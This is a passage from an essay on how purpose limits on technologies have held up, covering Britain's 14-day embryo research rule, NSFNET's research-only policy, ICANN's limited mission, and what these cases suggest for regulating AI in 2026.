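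According to a later Department of Health assessment, the 2008 Act updated the law while keeping its basic principles. It did keep the licence, the necessity test and the 14-day limit. But one of the eight permitted purposes is "increasing knowledge about the development of embryos", which covers most of what a scientist could want to do with an embryo. The list still excludes cosmetics, but medical research is now limited mainly by the necessity test and the 14-day limit.

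In 2015 the UK widened the permitted uses of embryos again, this time for treatment. Some women have faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and can pass on severe disease through them. Doctors can move the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria. The 2008 Act banned genetic changes to embryos for treatment, except that ministers could make regulations to permit this kind of embryo. They did so after the Commons voted 382 to 128 in favour. The HFEA approves each patient separately, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight babies born under the regulations.

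Each widening of the rules required a new decision made in public, so this was not function creep. That is a fairly good record for anyone who worried in 1984 that scientists would widen the rules by themselves, though it will be little comfort to people who think all embryo research is wrong.

### Two cases about the wording

Between these decisions, judges had to work out what the wording of the 1990 Act covered. Members of the same family brought both of the main cases, which reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

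The first concerned cloning. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". By 2001 it seemed possible to make one without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose nucleus had been removed. Bruno Quintavalle of the Pro-Life Alliance argued that the result was not an embryo under the Act. If so, the HFEA had no power over it, and anyone could have made cloned embryos without a licence. The Alliance wanted to expose this gap and force Parliament to act. A High Court judge agreed with Quintavalle, and within weeks Parliament banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman.

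In 2003 the House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had wanted to regulate live human embryos and had mentioned fertilisation because it knew of no other way to make one. He gave the example of an old law about dogs, which could not apply to cats but could apply to an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog.

The Act also banned replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, and Quintavalle argued that this outlawed the cloning technique. The judges did not extend the ban to it, because the technique replaces the nucleus of an egg, before any embryo exists. Cloning for research therefore needed a licence, but the HFEA could grant one.

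The second case was about choosing embryos. The Hashmi family had a young son with a serious blood disorder and wanted to use IVF to have a baby with matching tissue, so that cells from the baby's umbilical cord could treat him. The Act allowed clinics to test whether embryos were "suitable" to place in a woman. Josephine Quintavalle, who ran the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics, argued that a suitable embryo meant a healthy one, and that tissue type had nothing to do with whether the woman could carry a child.

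In 2005 the judges rejected this argument too. Lord Hoffmann held that "suitable" could mean suitable for this particular mother, given what she wanted, and that Parliament had left the HFEA to decide how far to go. On this reading the word would not rule out choosing embryos by eye colour, so only the HFEA would prevent a clinic from doing it.

The 2008 Act replaced the loose word with a list of permitted reasons for testing an embryo. The list includes tissue matching to treat a sick sibling, but not for the donation of a whole organ. The Act also bans sex selection except to avoid serious disease, and removes fertilisation from the definition of an embryo. In both cases, the courts had kept the earlier Act working until Parliament could specify what it wanted.

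### The limit comes within reach

The dissenters' prediction about time took much longer to test. When Parliament set the limit, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for more than five or six days, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body. In 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York reported that they had kept embryos alive almost to the limit before ending the experiments.

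So for its first quarter of a century, the rule forbade something no one could do. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, asks whether the rule was ever a moral constraint or only a symbol showing the public that some things are off limits. The rule's record before 2016 is little evidence of whether it could restrain a scientist who wanted to cross the limit. The record since then is more informative, because scientists have had both the means and a motive, and no case of a British laboratory going past fourteen days has come to light.

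The motive for extending the 14-day limit is to fill a gap in knowledge. Tissue from miscarriages and abortions becomes available at about 28 days, so researchers call the two weeks before that a black box. Organs begin to form in this period, and defects such as spina bifida also start then. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) proposes basing a new limit on this gap. It would allow research through the first four or five weeks, because embryos of that age are crucial for science and very hard to get in any other way. Setting the limit would then no longer require deciding on which day an embryo starts to matter morally. But a limit based on what scientists need will move whenever their needs change, as critics of embryo research have always feared.

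One argument for waiting to extend the limit is that scientists have only been able to study the second week of development since 2016 and still have much to learn from it. Another is that an embryo in a dish may develop differently from one in a womb, so results from the third week could mislead. Sarah Norcross of the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that campaigns for a longer limit, replies that the rule already holds back work on the second week. She says scientists avoid projects that come close to day fourteen because permission and funding are harder to get.

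The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, was the first major body to relax its position. Until 2021 its guidelines listed growing embryos past fourteen days as forbidden. That year the society removed the ban and called for public discussion, with specialist review of individual projects where local law and public opinion allowed them. The change had no legal effect in Britain, where an Act of Parliament sets the limit.

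The HFEA followed in November 2024, recommending that scientists be able to apply, project by project, to go beyond 14 days, up to a maximum of 28. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024) reports that Parliament would also have to change the words about the primitive streak, or the law would still stop the work at about two weeks.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) finished its own review and recommended a maximum of 30 days. The two extra days would give scientists more time to study the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Researchers who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the HFEA would make that limit an enforceable condition of the licence. This keeps the feature that Warnock valued most, because an inspector can check a 22-day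 limit as easily as a 14-day one, but it gives the regulator some of the judgement that Parliament had kept for itself.

The Nuffield review drew on a public dialogue that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. Norah Fogarty of King's College London, who worked on Niakan's OCT4 study, welcomed the effort to include groups that such exercises often miss. Smajdor objects that the participants heard about future benefits from the scientists who stand to gain from the change. She recalls that scientists once promised embryonic stem cells would cure all manner of diseases, and thinks those promises now look exaggerated. Her concern about who supplies the information is reasonable, although it is hard to see who else could explain what happens in the third week of development.

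None of this has changed the law, and the limit in late 2026 is still fourteen days. The HFEA also proposed wider reforms in 2023, and an article in PoliticsHome criticised the government for not formally responding to them. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker wanted ministers to be able to extend the limit through regulations (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The next month, the HFEA's chief executive picked out two bills of interest in the government's new programme, one about the health service and the other about regulators in general (HFEA, 2026).

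Ministers have had that power over research purposes since 1990, but never over the 14-day limit. This probably helps to explain why the list of purposes has grown so much while the limit has not changed. Researchers also could not keep embryos alive in culture to day 14 before 2016, which must explain a good deal too.

### Embryo models

Scientists can now also study early development without embryos, by coaxing stem cells to form clusters that organise themselves much as an embryo does, with no egg or sperm. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described a model that resembled a human embryo at day fourteen after growing for only eight days. Counting days, the great strength of the British rule, is of little use for such models because they have no day of fertilisation to count from and can skip the first week of development.

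It is also unclear whether the 1990 Act applies to embryo models. Since 2008 the Act has defined an embryo only as "a live human embryo", including an egg undergoing any process capable of producing one. British researchers generally assume that present models fall outside this definition, so they work without HFEA licences. The cloning case suggests that a court would give more weight to what a model is than to how it was made. If a model could grow into a baby, a judge would very likely call it an embryo. But the only sure way to find out whether it could would be to place it in a womb, which almost everyone wants to forbid.

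Parliament foresaw something like this, and the Act now lets ministers extend the word "embryo" by regulation to things that would otherwise fall outside it, provided that they contain no animal DNA. Ministers have not used this power for models. PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* describes a different solution, favoured by the Nuffield Council, in which the law would treat models as distinct from embryos but ban placing one in a human or an animal. It would also prevent anyone from developing a model that could feel pain, if that ever became possible.

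For now, British scientists rely on a voluntary code from 2024 and on the International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines, which since 2025 have asked for oversight of all stem-cell-based embryo models and a defined end point for each experiment. People are still debating which features of these models should count morally. In September 2026, *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr 2026) presented an ethical framework by the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues.

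Embryo models will not end the argument about the 14-day limit, because scientists can only tell how good a model is by comparing it with a real embryo. To check a model of a 20-day-old embryo, they would need a real one of that age.

### Whether the strict limit helped British science

Many people in Britain believe that the law helped scientists by restricting them. The UK Government's review of the 1990 Act concluded that the law had let science "flourish within agreed parameters" and had promoted public confidence. Harding argues that the Warnock committee built the consensus on which further innovation rested. *AI Needs You* calls the result "the most innovative and world-leading scientific regulation of the century", which *Silicon Sovereigns* describes as an overstatement. The review also notes that fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, to give people a child, which made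 it easier to agree on limits.

An official ethics board in the United States proposed the fourteen-day limit in 1979, as the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* recounts, but it never became law there. The government let the board lapse soon afterwards, and without the board's review it could not fund embryo research. Since 1996 Congress has attached a clause to the yearly health budget that bars federal money for research in which embryos are created or destroyed. No federal law sets a time limit for scientists who use private or state money, though some states have their own bans. American scientists have mostly kept to fourteen days anyway, as the Rockefeller team did.

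Britain's strict law did not put it clearly ahead of other countries, so strict law is not the key to good science. American scientists isolated the first human embryonic stem cells, partly with a company's money, and the Rockefeller team published its work on embryo culture at the same time as the Cambridge team. Britain's most famous achievement in the field, the first IVF baby, came twelve years before the Act. Births per fresh embryo transferred in British clinics rose from 8 per cent in 1991 to 31 per cent in 2023, but clinics in countries with very different laws have also become much better.

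Mitochondrial donation is better evidence for the British system. Since 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such treatments. In 2016 a New York doctor announced the birth of a baby after he had carried out the procedure in Mexico without comparable oversight. British doctors waited for Parliament to vote and for the HFEA to approve each patient, and they have since followed the children's health. Licensing helped here, but the fourteen-day limit played no part because doctors transfer the embryos to the womb within about a week.

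The best argument for the limit is that Britain might have banned embryo research without it. In February 1985 the Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have done so, and the bill failed only because it ran out of time. In 1990 members voted 364 to 193 to allow the research, the same year Germany banned it. Warnock believed that Parliament would never have permitted it on the word of scientists alone, and that it needed an independent committee with many members who were not scientists. Scientists also campaigned hard between the two votes, so the limit was not the only reason for the change. But it allowed hesitant members to vote for some research without approving all of it, and it barely restricted scientists' work at the time.

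## The early internet: a research-only rule, an open design and a narrow governing body

In 1990, NSFNET was the main long-distance network of the American internet. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that pays for much academic research, funded it and reserved it for research and education, officially barring ordinary commerce. By 1995, both the rule and the network were gone.

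The NSF's rule limited what people could use a network for. The internet's technical design and the bylaws of ICANN, which coordinates domain names, often come up in the same discussions, but they work differently. The design doesn't restrict what people use the internet for, and it makes such restrictions hard to enforce. The bylaws restrict ICANN itself rather than internet users.

### A network for research and education only

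The NSF started NSFNET in the mid-1980s, chiefly to connect universities to its supercomputers. Regional networks linked nearby campuses, and a backbone of fast long-distance lines joined the regions. Partan (1992), in *access to and acceptable use of NREN networks*, posted the NSF's acceptable use policy for the backbone as it stood that February. Under the policy, the backbone was to support "open research and education" in American research and teaching institutions, and in the research arms of companies "when engaged in open scholarly communication and research". The next sentence, "Use for other purposes is not acceptable", made the policy a list of permitted purposes.

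The NSF's policy for the backbone allowed researchers to write to colleagues abroad about their work, as long as the colleagues' networks gave American researchers access in return. Researchers could use the backbone to apply for research grants but not to raise money in other ways. Manufacturers could announce new laboratory instruments but not advertise them, and nobody could use the backbone to run a campus shop or sell tickets to sports events. Private business was unacceptable only if it was "extensive", so a small personal sale was presumably allowed. The NSF settled any questions about what the policy meant. The policy covered only the backbone, and the NSF expected the networks that connected to it to write their own rules.

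The NSF had loosened the wording in stages. From 1988 to mid-1990 a draft policy required traffic to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities", and in June 1990 the NSF changed this to research and education among academic institutions, according to *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*. The NSF added the clause about companies' research arms in March 1991, according to Living Internet's *NSFNET*. The February 1992 policy still restricted use by "for-profit institutions" as well as for-profit activities. The June 1992 version, reprinted in Living Internet's *Usenet Newsgroups Security*, mentions only the activities, so the test now depended on what users were doing rather than who they were.

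Someone would have had to read the messages to tell an announcement from an advertisement. The NSF could enforce its policy more crudely, by refusing to carry traffic over the backbone from networks that existed to sell access. Inbar (2009), in *Enforecment of NSFNET's Acceptable Use Policy*, recalled that when The World, a company that sold internet accounts to the public, went online in about 1991, its customers could not reach many parts of the internet directly. Staff there told him that the NSF's policy was the reason. A program for direct chat often failed to connect him and his friends, so they talked through chat servers that both sides could reach.

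Blocking of this sort affected all of The World's customers, including any who were scientists, but not a professor at a connected university who did business on the side. The NSF also used persuasion. In April 1992 the computer scientist David Farber passed on a rumour that American officials had threatened to cut off a Finnish network over some of its material. Stephen Wolff, who ran the NSF's networking division, replied in *Perot and AUP* (1992) that he knew of no such threat, but that the NSF had told the administrators of NORDUNET, the Nordic research network, that the material was inappropriate for the backbone.

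People disagree about how far users obeyed. An online dictionary, quoted in a question that Inbar answered, says people ignored the limits on commerce so widely that the NSF gave up on them in 1994. Wolff, in *Intra/Inter*, accepted that only a fraction of breaches come to light, but he was struck by "the lengths to which an extraordinary number" of companies and individuals went to comply. He had issued the policy, so he was hardly neutral. But his view is supported by the fact that companies paid for separate networks, which they would have had much less reason to build if the NSF had let all traffic through.

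These networks included UUNET's AlterNet, PSINet and CERFnet. The Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* recounts that they first exchanged traffic through NSFNET, as far as the policy allowed. In 1991 they opened the Commercial Internet Exchange to exchange traffic directly. A company could then send a price list across the country without using NSFNET's restricted lines.

The NSF had encouraged this because it planned to phase out its subsidies to the regional networks and wanted them to find paying customers. Keeping those customers' commercial traffic off the backbone gave private firms a reason to build long-distance lines, which helped to create a commercial network. *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020) attributes most of the decisions to Wolff, who made them as new demands arrived, well ahead of Congress, and used his power to interpret and enforce the policy to move the network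 towards private ownership.

The research-only rule also gave one firm an advantage, which shows why whoever enforces a purpose limit should not also sell the forbidden use. Advanced Network and Services, the contractor that ran the backbone, set up a subsidiary to sell commercial access while it was applying the research-only policy to its rivals. The rivals complained, and Congress held hearings. In their 2001 legal study, *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, Kesan and Shah blame the government for making important decisions without announcing them and for favouring its existing contractors.

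Congress changed the law in 1992 to let the NSF support researchers' access to networks that also carried substantial other traffic, if the additional uses would tend to make the networks better for research and education. Shah (2002), in *AUP (Acceptable Use Policy)*, credits this legislation with leading the NSF to allow commercial use, after commercial pressure had already relaxed the policy. Research remained the stated purpose, and commerce became a means to it. The test was easy to meet, since almost any paying customer helps to spread the cost of a line.

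In April 1995 the NSF shut down the NSFNET backbone, and the policy governing its use ended with it. The regional networks then bought their connections from private companies. Wolff believed that any publicly funded activity needs a rule against misusing taxpayers' money, and on this view the NSFNET policy was a condition of a subsidy. The policy worked while the NSF paid for the best long-distance lines in the country, but it mattered less as more private lines opened.

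### A network built for any purpose

NSFNET's equipment could carry any kind of data. The internet breaks data into packets, each labelled with a destination address, and machines called routers pass each packet along towards that address. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued for keeping the middle of such a network simple. They reasoned that the network cannot perform some functions completely and correctly without help from the programs at the two ends, so building such a function into the network is worthwhile only if it improves performance.

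"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses moving a file from computer A to computer B as its main example. A program on A reads the file from the disk and hands it to the network, which carries it to B in packets, and a program on B writes it to the disk there. The network may lose or garble a packet. But A's disk may also misread the file, the software on either computer may copy it incorrectly, or one of the computers may crash halfway through. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the lost and garbled packets.

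Saltzer and colleagues propose storing the file with a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents. After B has written the file to disk, it reads the file back, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the result differs from the stored checksum, the program tries again. This check catches errors wherever they arise, and the program would need it even if the network never lost a packet.

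Programmers at MIT assumed that their network transferred data reliably because it checked packets on each hop between gateways, the machines that joined its parts. But nothing protected the data while it was stored in a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it handled. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

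The argument still leaves room for the network to correct some errors, which is well worth doing even if the correction isn't perfect. Suppose the network loses one packet in a hundred. A file of 100 packets then arrives whole about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100), so a program that resends the whole file after every failure needs about three attempts on average. A file of 1,000 packets would need more than 23,000 attempts.

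This argument was about engineering, but it has a consequence for purpose limits. A router needs a packet's destination, not the reason for sending it, so it handles part of a physics paper in the same way as part of a price list. A message's purpose depends on what the sender and receiver mean to do with it, and addresses do not reveal that. This is why the NSF's blocking was so crude. The backbone could refuse packets from The World because of where they came from, but it could not pick out the commercial half of a professor's email.

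Network operators can look inside packets, and some governments have them do so on a large scale to censor. This inspection takes extra machinery, and users can prevent much of it with encryption, which scrambles the contents so that only the two ends can read them. Saltzer and colleagues had already recommended encrypting at the ends, partly so that users would not have to trust the network with their keys.

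"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also says the network should encrypt everything automatically when its owner wants to stop "a misbehaving user or application program" from deliberately sending out secrets. This case shows a limit of the end-to-end argument. A checksum works because the people at both ends want the file to arrive intact. But a buyer and a seller may both want to break a ban on commerce, in which case somebody between them has to enforce it.

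### The case for openness, and what it costs

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, made a well-known case for this openness in *The Generative Internet* (2006) and a book two years later. He calls a technology generative if a wide range of people can use it to produce things its makers did not expect, without asking anyone's permission. Tim Berners-Lee launched the World Wide Web from CERN, the European physics laboratory, without needing approval from any network operator. Commercial services of the time, such as CompuServe, chose which features their subscribers could have, and Zittrain thinks the internet overtook them largely because it had no such gatekeeper.

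The web's history also shows that a purpose limit can coexist with an open design. Berners-Lee built the web to help physicists share information, which the NSFNET policy permitted, and it began to spread through universities while the research-only rule still applied. The rule excluded online shops but allowed new kinds of software. A scope limit, such as building the network to carry only email and files, could have excluded the web.

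The open design also let people do harmful things without permission. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled thousands of them, by a common estimate a tenth of the internet. Email had no reliable check of senders' identities, and sending a million messages cost little more than sending one, so spam flourished once businesses began using the internet. For many years most traffic was also unencrypted, so anyone with access to a cable could copy and read it. Under the end-to-end argument, much of the work of security falls to the ends of the network, where most users are not security experts.

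Zittrain fears that people tired of viruses will choose locked devices, where the maker decides what software may run and can change the device remotely after selling it. A government could then pressure the maker. He warns that insisting on a neutral network could hasten this, because if nobody stops attacks within the network, users may accept much stricter controls on their own machines. He wants enough security to keep open machines tolerable, but it is hard to say how much that is, and locked phones suit many people very well.

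David Clark, who helped formulate the end-to-end argument, came to think that engineers also needed to plan for conflict. *Tussle in Cyberspace* (2002), which he wrote with three colleagues, pointed out that the people who use and run the internet no longer share a purpose. Users want privacy while governments want to intercept messages, and music fans want to swap songs while record companies want to stop them. The paper called such continuing conflicts "tussles" and argued that engineers should not try to settle them in advance, because the losers will break or work around a design that guarantees their defeat. A good design should instead let the outcome differ from place to place and give users choices, such as which mail server to use. It should also separate functions so that a fight over one does not damage another.

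Domain names were one of their examples of functions that engineers had failed to separate. A domain name helps computers find a machine, but it can also contain a trademark, so disputes over trademarks spread into a system that the whole internet relies on.

This is good advice for a designer, but it offers little help to someone who wants a particular limit to last. In these terms, a purpose limit is one side's aim in a conflict, and the other side will keep contesting it. That fairly describes what happened to the NSF's rule, although the NSF itself was also helping the other side.

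### ICANN's limited mission

ICANN, a private non-profit corporation in California, took on the coordination of domain names in 1998. Its responsibilities include the root zone, the master list that computers use to find the operators of .com, .org, .ru and every other top-level domain. Anyone who can delete entries from that list controls one of the internet's few chokepoints. Unlike the NSF's rule, which restrained users, ICANN's bylaws restrain ICANN itself.

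ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) limit the institution to a list of permitted purposes. They define its mission as ensuring the stable and secure operation of the internet's "unique identifier systems", meaning names, numerical addresses and some technical registers, and state that ICANN "shall not act outside its Mission". ICANN may not impose rules on services that use these identifiers, or on the content those services carry, except within the scope of that mission.

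The bylaws contain exceptions. ICANN may consider that domain names are also words, which allows for policies on trademarks. It may make and enforce contracts that serve its mission, including public-interest promises by registries, the operators of top-level domains. Nobody may use the mission clause to challenge registry contracts that were in force on 1 October 2016, or later ones on much the same terms.

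On that date the US government gave up the contract through which it had overseen ICANN's central technical functions. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, links the change to distrust of the United States after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. Without the contract, keeping ICANN within its limits depended more on the mission clause. A party that ICANN has harmed can bring a case before an independent panel, whose decisions are binding.

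BTW Media's *mission limitation after the transition* praises the clause for being specific but doubts that many people can afford to use it. A challenger has to show a material injury, assemble a record and pay specialist lawyers, perhaps while ICANN goes ahead with the disputed plan. Groups that represent parts of the internet community can bring a case together, but three of them must support it and no more than one may object. An overreach that harms many people slightly could easily go unchallenged. Rewriting the limit is harder for ICANN, because its board cannot change the most basic bylaws without these groups' approval. They approved a change in July 2026, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026), but it concerned articles about reviewing ICANN's technical work, not the mission.

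#### The sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. Many charities and campaign groups use .org addresses. Ethos planned to turn the registry into a for-profit company with US$360 million of debt. ICANN told the *Financial Times* that it "does not have authority over the proposed acquisition", as Domain Name Wire reported at the time, but its board blocked the deal on 30 April 2020.

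ICANN's board used a clause in the registry's contract that required ICANN's written consent to a change of control, which ICANN could not withhold unreasonably. Several of the directors' reasons in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) concern keeping the domain running. The debt would not benefit the registry, which managed more than 10.5 million domain names and might be unable to repay the loan if its financial forecasts proved wrong. Ethos had no record of running a registry, and the directors did not get full details of who the investors were.

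The directors also gave weight to broader considerations, namely the registry's non-profit status, its nearly twenty years of service to non-commercial users, and the public interest. They were also under pressure from the attorney general of California, who supervises non-profit bodies there and had sent ICANN a subpoena in January. In April the attorney general wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". The directors treated the letter as support for their decision but said it did not determine the result.

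Ethos replied that the refusal "sets a dangerous precedent with broad industry implications" (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). It had some grounds for complaint, since for-profit companies run other large domains and ICANN's directors said they were not judging that practice. The worry about debt fits ICANN's mission easily, because a bankrupt registry could put millions of addresses at risk. The concern for .org's non-profit character fits less well, though ICANN had chosen this operator in 2002 partly for that character. A board that can weigh the public interest as a whole has considerable freedom, even when its mission looks narrow on paper.

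In another respect, the refusal kept ICANN's role small. Ethos had offered binding promises, including a cap on price rises until June 2027 and a council that could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and users' data. ICANN's directors did not want it to enforce these promises or take over a relationship that the registry had managed by itself.

ICANN later faced a similar problem when it planned a new round of top-level domains, whose operators might want to make promises about website content. The registries and the companies that sell domain names told ICANN to keep such promises out of its contracts, and ICANN eventually said it would not police content, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN: We will NOT police content*.

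#### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister wrote to ICANN on behalf of the people of Ukraine, asking for "strict sanctions" on Russia through the domain name system (Fedorov, 2022). The government wanted ICANN to withdraw Russia's top-level domains, including .ru, and to act against the security certificates of Russian sites and the root servers in Russia, which hold copies of the master list of top-level domains. One aim was to hinder propaganda for the invasion.

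ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later, partly because ICANN could not do some of what Ukraine had asked. Other companies issue the certificates, and independent operators run the root servers. *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (internetnews.me, 2022) quotes his reasons at length.

The domains were a different matter, because ICANN processes changes to the root zone and so stood very close to a chokepoint. Marby objected that ICANN lacked the authority to act. Globally agreed policies let it act on requests from the authorised parties in a country, but not disconnect a country at the request of another. He also wrote that ICANN has "no sanction-levying authority", as Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* reports. The next day Olive, an ICANN executive, told the organisation's community leaders that no one actor can control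 the internet or shut it down (Olive 2022, *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*). That is true of the internet as a whole, but it rather understates what deleting .ru could have done. Computers outside Russia would gradually have stopped finding addresses that end in .ru, whether they belonged to a state broadcaster or a hospital. Operators inside Russia might have kept those addresses working by using a copy of the old root zone.

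Marby argued that if ICANN acted for one country against another, it would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system. He did not spell out every step, but if ICANN became a means of punishment, any government with powerful enemies would have a reason to build its own naming system. A supporter of Ukraine could answer that refusing to act against an invader is also a political choice. Even so, ICANN was not necessarily the right body to make a different choice, and governments could still impose sanctions under their own laws.

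Both decisions kept things as they were, but the .org decision put more strain on ICANN's mission. A contract gave ICANN a decision to make about .org, and a state official with power over ICANN was telling it how to decide. ICANN had no comparable contract for .ru, and abandoning neutrality would have endangered its own position. The limit was therefore easier to keep in the .ru case, where ICANN had more to lose by breaking it. The limit restrains only ICANN, so an American court can still order the American company that runs .com to take away a particular name.

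### Commerce, surveillance and the founders' purposes

The people who built the internet did not agree on what it was for. The Pentagon paid for its forerunner, the ARPANET; the NSF wanted a tool for science; and many engineers hoped for a means of communication open to everyone. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, Harding describes the early internet as "a story of convergence" among 1960s idealists and their disillusioned contemporaries, business leaders, modernising politicians and the internet's own community. She admires ICANN as the result of "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms", but she also gives the state much of the credit. In her 2020 essay, she argued that the Clinton administration wanted a framework for the early internet, and that government guidance led to an authority under which further innovation was possible.

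After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American intelligence agencies greatly widened their collection of communications, much of it in secret. In 2013 Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency obtained data from large internet companies and tapped the cables between countries. Harding describes how these disclosures broke people's trust in their democratic governments. Trust fell further when people discovered that companies were gathering vast amounts of personal data to make money. She writes that AI is arriving "in an environment of shattered trust".

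In Harding's account, public-spirited people built something open, and governments and companies abused it. The reviewer in *Silicon Sovereigns* points out that the openness itself allowed the spread of tools for surveillance and for making money from people's attention. This seems right, and it weakens the case for treating the early internet as a model of a well-limited technology. ICANN mostly kept to its mission throughout, but advertisers and intelligence agencies didn't need anything from it.

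Many people see the end of the research-only rule as the internet's great success. By 2001, six years after the backbone closed, more than 100 million people in the United States were online, and Kesan and Shah cite an estimate of $919 billion for that year's electronic commerce. Universities could not have paid for a network of that size. It is also far from clear that keeping the rule would have given the public a non-commercial internet. Services such as CompuServe were already selling access to networks they controlled, and people would probably have joined those instead.

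Kesan and Shah accept that privatisation was right but think the government did it badly. A few large companies came to dominate the backbone business. The government also gave a monopoly in the domain-name market to Network Solutions, a company that sold for $3.9 million in 1995 and grew to a stock-market value of $21 billion. Kesan and Shah also call the redesign of the network a lost opportunity to address social concerns. The NSF could have dropped the research-only rule and still set conditions, for example on how the private networks had to connect with each other.

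Keeping the research-only rule would not have prevented the surveillance, because it restricted what people sent over the backbone and did not restrict anyone who was watching. Commerce did make surveillance far more rewarding, because companies collected records of what people bought, read and searched for, and intelligence agencies could then demand those records. This was function creep on a very large scale, the kind of problem European data law tries to prevent with rules about stated purposes.

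In 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, responded by declaring that mass monitoring is an attack and that designers should try to make it harder. Encryption soon covered most web traffic. It protects people from anyone who taps a cable, but it does not protect the records that a company already holds. It also leaves network operators even less able to tell what packets are for.

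## Whether the historical cases carry over to AI

How hard a limit is to keep depends on the wording of the rule, but also on how many people or states could break it, how much it would cost them to gain the ability, and how much money they would make by breaking it. In these respects, AI is partly like spaceflight in 1967 and partly like NSFNET.

| | Nuclear weapons in orbit | British embryo research | NSFNET | AI in 2026 |
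|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Keeping weapons of mass destruction out of orbit | A list of medical and scientific purposes | Research and education | No single purpose; each law or contract has its own |
| Where the line lies | At stationing such a weapon; a missile may pass through | A licence for each project, and day 14 | At other uses, such as "extensive" private business | Differs between countries, suppliers and products |
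| Who can stop a breach | Governments can stop companies; nobody licenses governments | The HFEA and the courts | The NSF, by refusing traffic | Suppliers, cloud and chip companies, and governments; hardly anyone once users have their own copy |
| How anyone notices | Tracking shows a satellite but not its contents | Inspections and laboratory records | The network that traffic comes from | The supplier's logs, if the supplier runs the model |
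| How the limit changes | By amendment, which binds only states that accept it | Parliament changes it; ministers can add purposes | The NSF rewrote it, and Congress changed the law | Suppliers rewrite their terms; governments pass laws |
| Number of actors | Two states in 1967 | A small number of laboratories | One backbone, a great many users | A few leading developers, a vast number of users |
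| Cost of entry | A national space programme | A laboratory, trained staff and donated embryos | A computer and a connection | Enormous to train a leading model, small to use one |
| Commercial gain from a breach | Almost none | Small | Large | Often large |

NSFNET's rule ended soonest of the three, and it was also the one that the most people could break, at the lowest cost and for the most profit. Three cases can't prove that such rules end sooner, and the NSF wanted commercial networks to grow anyway. Still, NSFNET should worry anyone who hopes to limit what AI's customers do, because those customers resemble its users. Only the companies that build the leading models are at all like the United States and the Soviet Union when they signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967.

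ICANN is harder to compare with AI, because its bylaws restrain a single organisation. The Morning Star review of Harding's book points out that ICANN regulates internet addresses and not what people use the internet for, which it calls "a much bigger can of worms". A limit on AI would have to cover what people use AI for.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between the United States and China and one between about five companies, or perhaps only two. He lists nine constraints on them, including chips, electricity, money and public opposition, but not American regulation. In March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review before release. Yet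 that same month the government used a chokepoint to make Anthropic withdraw its latest model, without any settled rule about what the chokepoint was for.

### Criticism of Harding's examples

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the law professor Simon Chesterman doubts that Harding chose the right historical cases. His best point is that fertility treatment has a clear goal. AI as a whole has no such goal, though a particular use of it may. If a program is meant to find tumours in scans, a regulator could probably say what would count as using it for something else. The embryo rules are therefore a better model for limits on particular uses of AI than for a limit on AI in general.

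Chesterman also finds reproduction an odd model of good policy, since it has become one of the most divisive subjects in American politics. The Morning Star reviewer credits the Warnock committee with taking IVF out of British political fights. Both can be right, because Britain reached a lasting settlement on the same technology and the United States did not. An agreement on AI in one country would therefore not necessarily spread to others.

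He objects that private interests now drive space activity, with Elon Musk, also a leading figure in AI, dominating the American programme. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the Outer Space Treaty handles private firms better than states. But a government that depends on one company for most of its launches may hesitate to refuse that company anything, and the same could happen with AI.

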